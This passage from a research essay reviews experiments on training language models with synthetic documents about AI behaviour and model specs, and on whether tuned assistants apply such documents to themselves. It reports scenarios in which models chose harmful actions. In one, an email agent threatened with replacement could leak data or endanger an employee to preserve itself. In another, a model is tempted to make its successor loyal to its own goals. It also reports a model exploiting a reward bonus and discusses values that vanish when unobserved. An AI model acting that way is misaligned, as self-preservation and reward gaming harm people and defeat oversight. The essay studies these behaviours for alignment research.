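
R(y) = sentiment(y) + 10 · german(y)

where sentiment(y) runs from 0 to 1 and german(y) is 1 for a review in German and 0 otherwise. After 500 steps the model wrote in German 88% of the time and earned an average reward of 9.16. A control model, which had read everything except the descriptions of Pangolin, never discovered the bonus and earned 0.95.

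After this training, the first model tended to write in German even when the prompt named a different chatbot. The documents had helped it find a behavior that training rewarded, but the behavior no longer depended on them. So an assistant that behaves as an earlier document described may no longer be using the document's content, let alone applying it to itself.

### Changing what the corpus says about AI

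*Alignment Pretraining* included the documents in pretraining, whereas the chatbot experiments added them afterward. The researchers built four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each pretrained on about 500 billion tokens and midtrained on another 50 billion. One model was trained on ordinary web text. Another was trained on text filtered to remove most discussion of AI, which cut 9.3% of the pretraining data. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% of synthetic documents, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices and behaved either badly or well.

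The researchers then gave the base models 4,174 scenarios, each with one acceptable and one harmful action. In one, the model had to choose whether to make its successor loyal to its developers' goals or to its own. The base models had already trained on multiple-choice questions during midtraining, and the prompts described the models as AI assistants. The table shows how often they chose the harmful action. The researchers wrote synthetic documents about situations like those in the first set of questions, but none for the second set.

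| Text about AI in the corpus | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

A model that guessed would choose the harmful action half the time. The rise from 45% to 51% is therefore weak evidence that the model had learned to behave badly, since a model that understood the questions less well would also move towards 50%. The fall to 9% is much more informative, and so is the fall to 6% on questions with no matching documents.

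After identical tuning, and with a system prompt to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI chose the harmful action in 9% of cases, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The effect of documents about badly behaved AI did not persist in the same way, and the model trained on them ended up better behaved than the one trained on ordinary text. One possible reason is that these documents gave the model a clearer concept of bad behaviour, which made such behaviour easier to suppress through tuning.

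These results provide little evidence about self-location. The documents described AI systems in general, and the prompt identified the model as one before tuning. After tuning, a question about designing "your successor model" still made it fairly clear that the model was an AI system. None of the questions were about what the model had read or how it was trained.

Synthetic documents added only near the end of base training had a similar effect after tuning to documents included throughout. The researchers gave one version of the model its synthetic documents only in the last 1% of base training, using about a tenth as many synthetic tokens. In the comparison of stages, this version chose the harmful action in 15.2% of cases after tuning, compared with 13.2% for the model that had read such documents throughout. For the base models, late documents had a larger effect than early ones. A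 developer could therefore probably add descriptions of an assistant shortly before chat tuning, once the developer has decided what the assistant should be like.

The effect seems to be smaller after heavier post-training. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tested the same documents on a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini. One copy was trained on 230,000 documents about AI behaving well, one on the same number about AI behaving badly, and one on neither. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, with no safety training.

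On the original multiple-choice questions, the three models still ranked in the expected order, though with smaller gaps. On most tests of ordinary conversation, the models that had read about good or bad behaviour had similar scores, and both did at least as well as the model that had read neither kind of document. On one conversation test, the model that had read about bad behaviour did better than the one that had read about good behaviour. On tests in which the models carried out tasks, their average scores did not differ significantly.

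OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents may have made AI misbehaviour more salient. This would fit a model that learns from documents what AI systems might do, and from later training which of those things the assistant does. If the model had taken the documents as descriptions of itself, those about bad behaviour should have made it behave worse.

Tuning on an unrelated subject can remove the effect of documents a model was trained on earlier. Unlike *Alignment Pretraining*, which spread a large volume of documents through training, *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) used LoRA to train the Llama 3.1 8B base model on synthetic documents about compassion. The resulting advantage disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction tuning. If facts about a model's training faded as easily, a tuned model could fail to report something that its base version had learned.

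### Documents about the intended assistant

A developer can make the link to a particular assistant explicit. Some developers publish a model spec, a document describing how their assistant should behave and why. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents discussing such a spec before training them on example conversations. They tested whether the documents could determine what a model learned from examples with more than one possible explanation.

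In the researchers' simplest experiment, an assistant prefers cream cheese to Brie, which might be because it values affordable things or because it likes American ones. They wrote a spec for each reason and trained two copies of the Llama 3.1 8B base model, each on documents about a different spec. They then trained both copies on identical conversations in which the assistant stated its taste in cheese.

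The resulting assistants generalised differently. The one trained on documents that attributed the preference to price favoured cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the one trained on documents that attributed it to a liking for America took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Models trained on the documents and then given only general instruction tuning, with no cheese conversations, showed the intended values less strongly. The results are averages over four training runs.

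If this result is reliable, it comes close to showing that third-person descriptions can later become true of the assistant that says "I". The base model read about an assistant, chat tuning created that assistant, and the assistant had values that appeared in the documents but not in the conversations. The documents may still have worked by strengthening the model's association between cream cheese and low prices, without the model recognizing itself as the assistant they described. One check would be to keep the documents about Llama but give the assistant a different name in the tuning data. If it adopted the values just as strongly, the name would not be what connected it to the documents.

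*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) casts doubt on how reliable the result is. It describes an approximate reproduction of the cheese experiment on six models, approximate because some of the original data and scoring code were unavailable. The researchers trained versions of each model with and without the documents (D), and with and without the cheese conversations (C). Where T is the strength of the value in the finished model, they calculated

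T(D and C) − T(C only) − T(D only) + T(neither)

The interaction between the documents and the conversations is positive if their combined effect is larger than the sum of their separate effects. Suppose a model prefers the cheaper option 40% of the time with neither, 45% with only the documents, 50% with only the conversations and 70% with both. The interaction is then 70 − 50 − 45 + 40 = 15 percentage points. Without this calculation, a researcher might credit the documents with a change that came from the conversations alone. For example, training on conversations about cream cheese might make a model more pro-American even without the documents.

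The reproduction found some effects of both kinds of training, but they varied a lot between models, and it concluded that the effects of this kind of training at this scale were "small and inconsistent". It also scored only each model's most likely answer, which can miss changes in probability too small to alter that answer. So the original result may hold for one model and one way of scoring, but not for base models in general.

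Li and colleagues saw much larger effects in a test of harmful behaviour. In the test, a model working as a company's email agent discovers that the company may replace it, and could prevent this by leaking data or endangering an employee. Their spec for this experiment included reasons why a model should not put its own preservation first.

| Harmful behaviour | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
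| Before the added training | 68% | 54% |
| Example conversations with written reasoning, no documents | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then example conversations | 5% | 7% |

Qwen3-32B reached nearly the same low rate without the documents after tuning on enough example conversations that included written reasoning. At least in this model, the documents therefore seem to have made later tuning more efficient without adding anything the model couldn't have learned from tuning alone.

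These figures also cannot show how a model uses documents it read before it had a persona. One of the researchers explained in an online discussion that they gave the documents to instruction-tuned models in this test because they wanted to know whether the method would improve finished products. Only the cheese experiment, whose results were harder to reproduce, gave the documents to a base model first.

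### Stating a trait before showing it

Behaviour is an indirect measure of what a model knows. In an informal research update, Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team described a similar experiment that also measured what the model could state. The team trained versions of Gemini 3 Flash on synthetic forum threads, emails, blog posts and research papers about a world in which Gemini has certain good traits, then tuned them on conversations in which the assistant showed these traits.

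To test recall, the team asked open questions, such as which principles a language model should follow when it deals with people. Another model scored each point in the answer from 0 to 2 by how well it matched a trait on the team's list. Midtraining improved these scores much more than the example conversations alone did. Recall also improved before behavior in conversation did. Early midtrained models could state the traits but did not reliably show them when conversing.

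In much smaller models, Berglund's group saw the same gap between recalling a description and acting on it. Here, though, the documents were about Gemini and the questions were about language models in general. A model could have learned that good assistants resist pressure from users without learning that Gemini does, or that it is itself Gemini. Asking the same question about "Gemini" and then about "you" would separate these possibilities.

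The DeepMind team spent many weeks without getting positive results from midtraining, and its models often lost other abilities. The team suspects that starting from a pretrained checkpoint instead of a post-trained one was one of the things that eventually helped. Its explanation concerns skills rather than identity. Training a finished assistant on plain documents can make it forget how to chat or use tools, which a pretrained model has not yet learned to do.

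### Can a later persona use what the base model read?

In the online discussion of model spec midtraining, one reader argued that a model should learn about its spec before it has any concept of itself. It would then be more likely to conclude "I am Llama, and this is what I am like". A model that already had an identity might instead conclude that people wanted it to act a part, and play along for now.

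The researcher who replied said that the method normally follows the order the reader wanted. The base model reads the documents before it knows that it is Llama, which it learns later during instruction tuning. The researcher added that a sufficiently capable model might later work out that some of the documents were synthetic, even if it read them before it had any self-awareness.

In a separate discussion, another commenter expected something like this. They thought that real and synthetic documents leave different traces during pretraining, but that the base model has no personality of its own to connect them to. In their view, once post-training creates a personality, it uses those traces to reason about how developers trained the model. The other person in the exchange thought this would require the model either to be self-aware during pretraining or to be able to recall the documents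 in rich detail later.

Everyone in these exchanges assumed that a base model does not take the documents to be about itself. They disagreed about whether a later persona could recover only what the documents say about the assistant, or also the fact that developers wrote them to shape it. The cheese experiment offers some support for the first possibility, but none of the experiments above tested the second.

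An experiment with two invented models could test the first possibility. Researchers would train a base model on many differently worded documents saying that developers trained a model called Tern in Norway and another called Wren in Chile. They would then tune two copies on conversations that are identical except for the model's name, which is Tern in one set and Wren in the other. Neither set would mention a country. The table shows the answers that each view predicts for the copy called Tern.

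| Stage and question | Base model already applies the facts to itself | Persona applies them after tuning | Persona cannot use them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning: "Where did developers train Tern?" | Norway | Norway | Norway |
| Before tuning: "Where did developers train you?" | A consistent answer, even with no name in the prompt | No preference between Norway and Chile | No preference |
| After tuning: "Where did developers train you?" | Norway, if tuning keeps the link or replaces it with the name | Norway | A guess, or "I don't know" |
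| After tuning: "Where did developers train Tern?" | Norway | Norway | Norway |

When asked about itself, the copy called Wren should answer Chile wherever the copy called Tern answers Norway. If both gave the same country, they would probably be repeating the one they associated more strongly with AI. The last question tests whether a tuned copy can still name the country where developers trained Tern. If it couldn't, its failure to answer about itself would show only that tuning had erased the fact.

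A base model would have no good reason to choose either country for "you", since nothing in the documents shows which of the two models it is. Researchers would need to check a consistent answer across many prompts before taking it as a sign of self-location.

Testing whether a persona can tell that developers wrote some of its documents is harder, because a capable model could recognise synthetic text by its style without having read it in training. Researchers could split a collection of synthetic and human-written documents between two copies of a base model, with each copy reading a different half of each kind. After tuning both copies identically, they would ask each one which documents a developer had probably written to train an assistant. If each copy separated synthetic from human-written text better in the half it had read, this would suggest that it was using traces from pretraining.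 Familiarity alone could not produce this result, because each copy would be equally familiar with both kinds of text in its own half.

Checking whether a model only acts as if it holds the values in the spec requires a direct comparison of the two orders, with the same model, documents and tests. Researchers would train one copy of Llama on the spec documents before instruction tuning and another copy afterwards, then train both on the same example conversations. Similar behaviour on ordinary tests would not settle the question, because a model that was only acting would behave the same way. The researchers would also have to test whether either copy dropped those values when the prompt suggested that nobody was checking.
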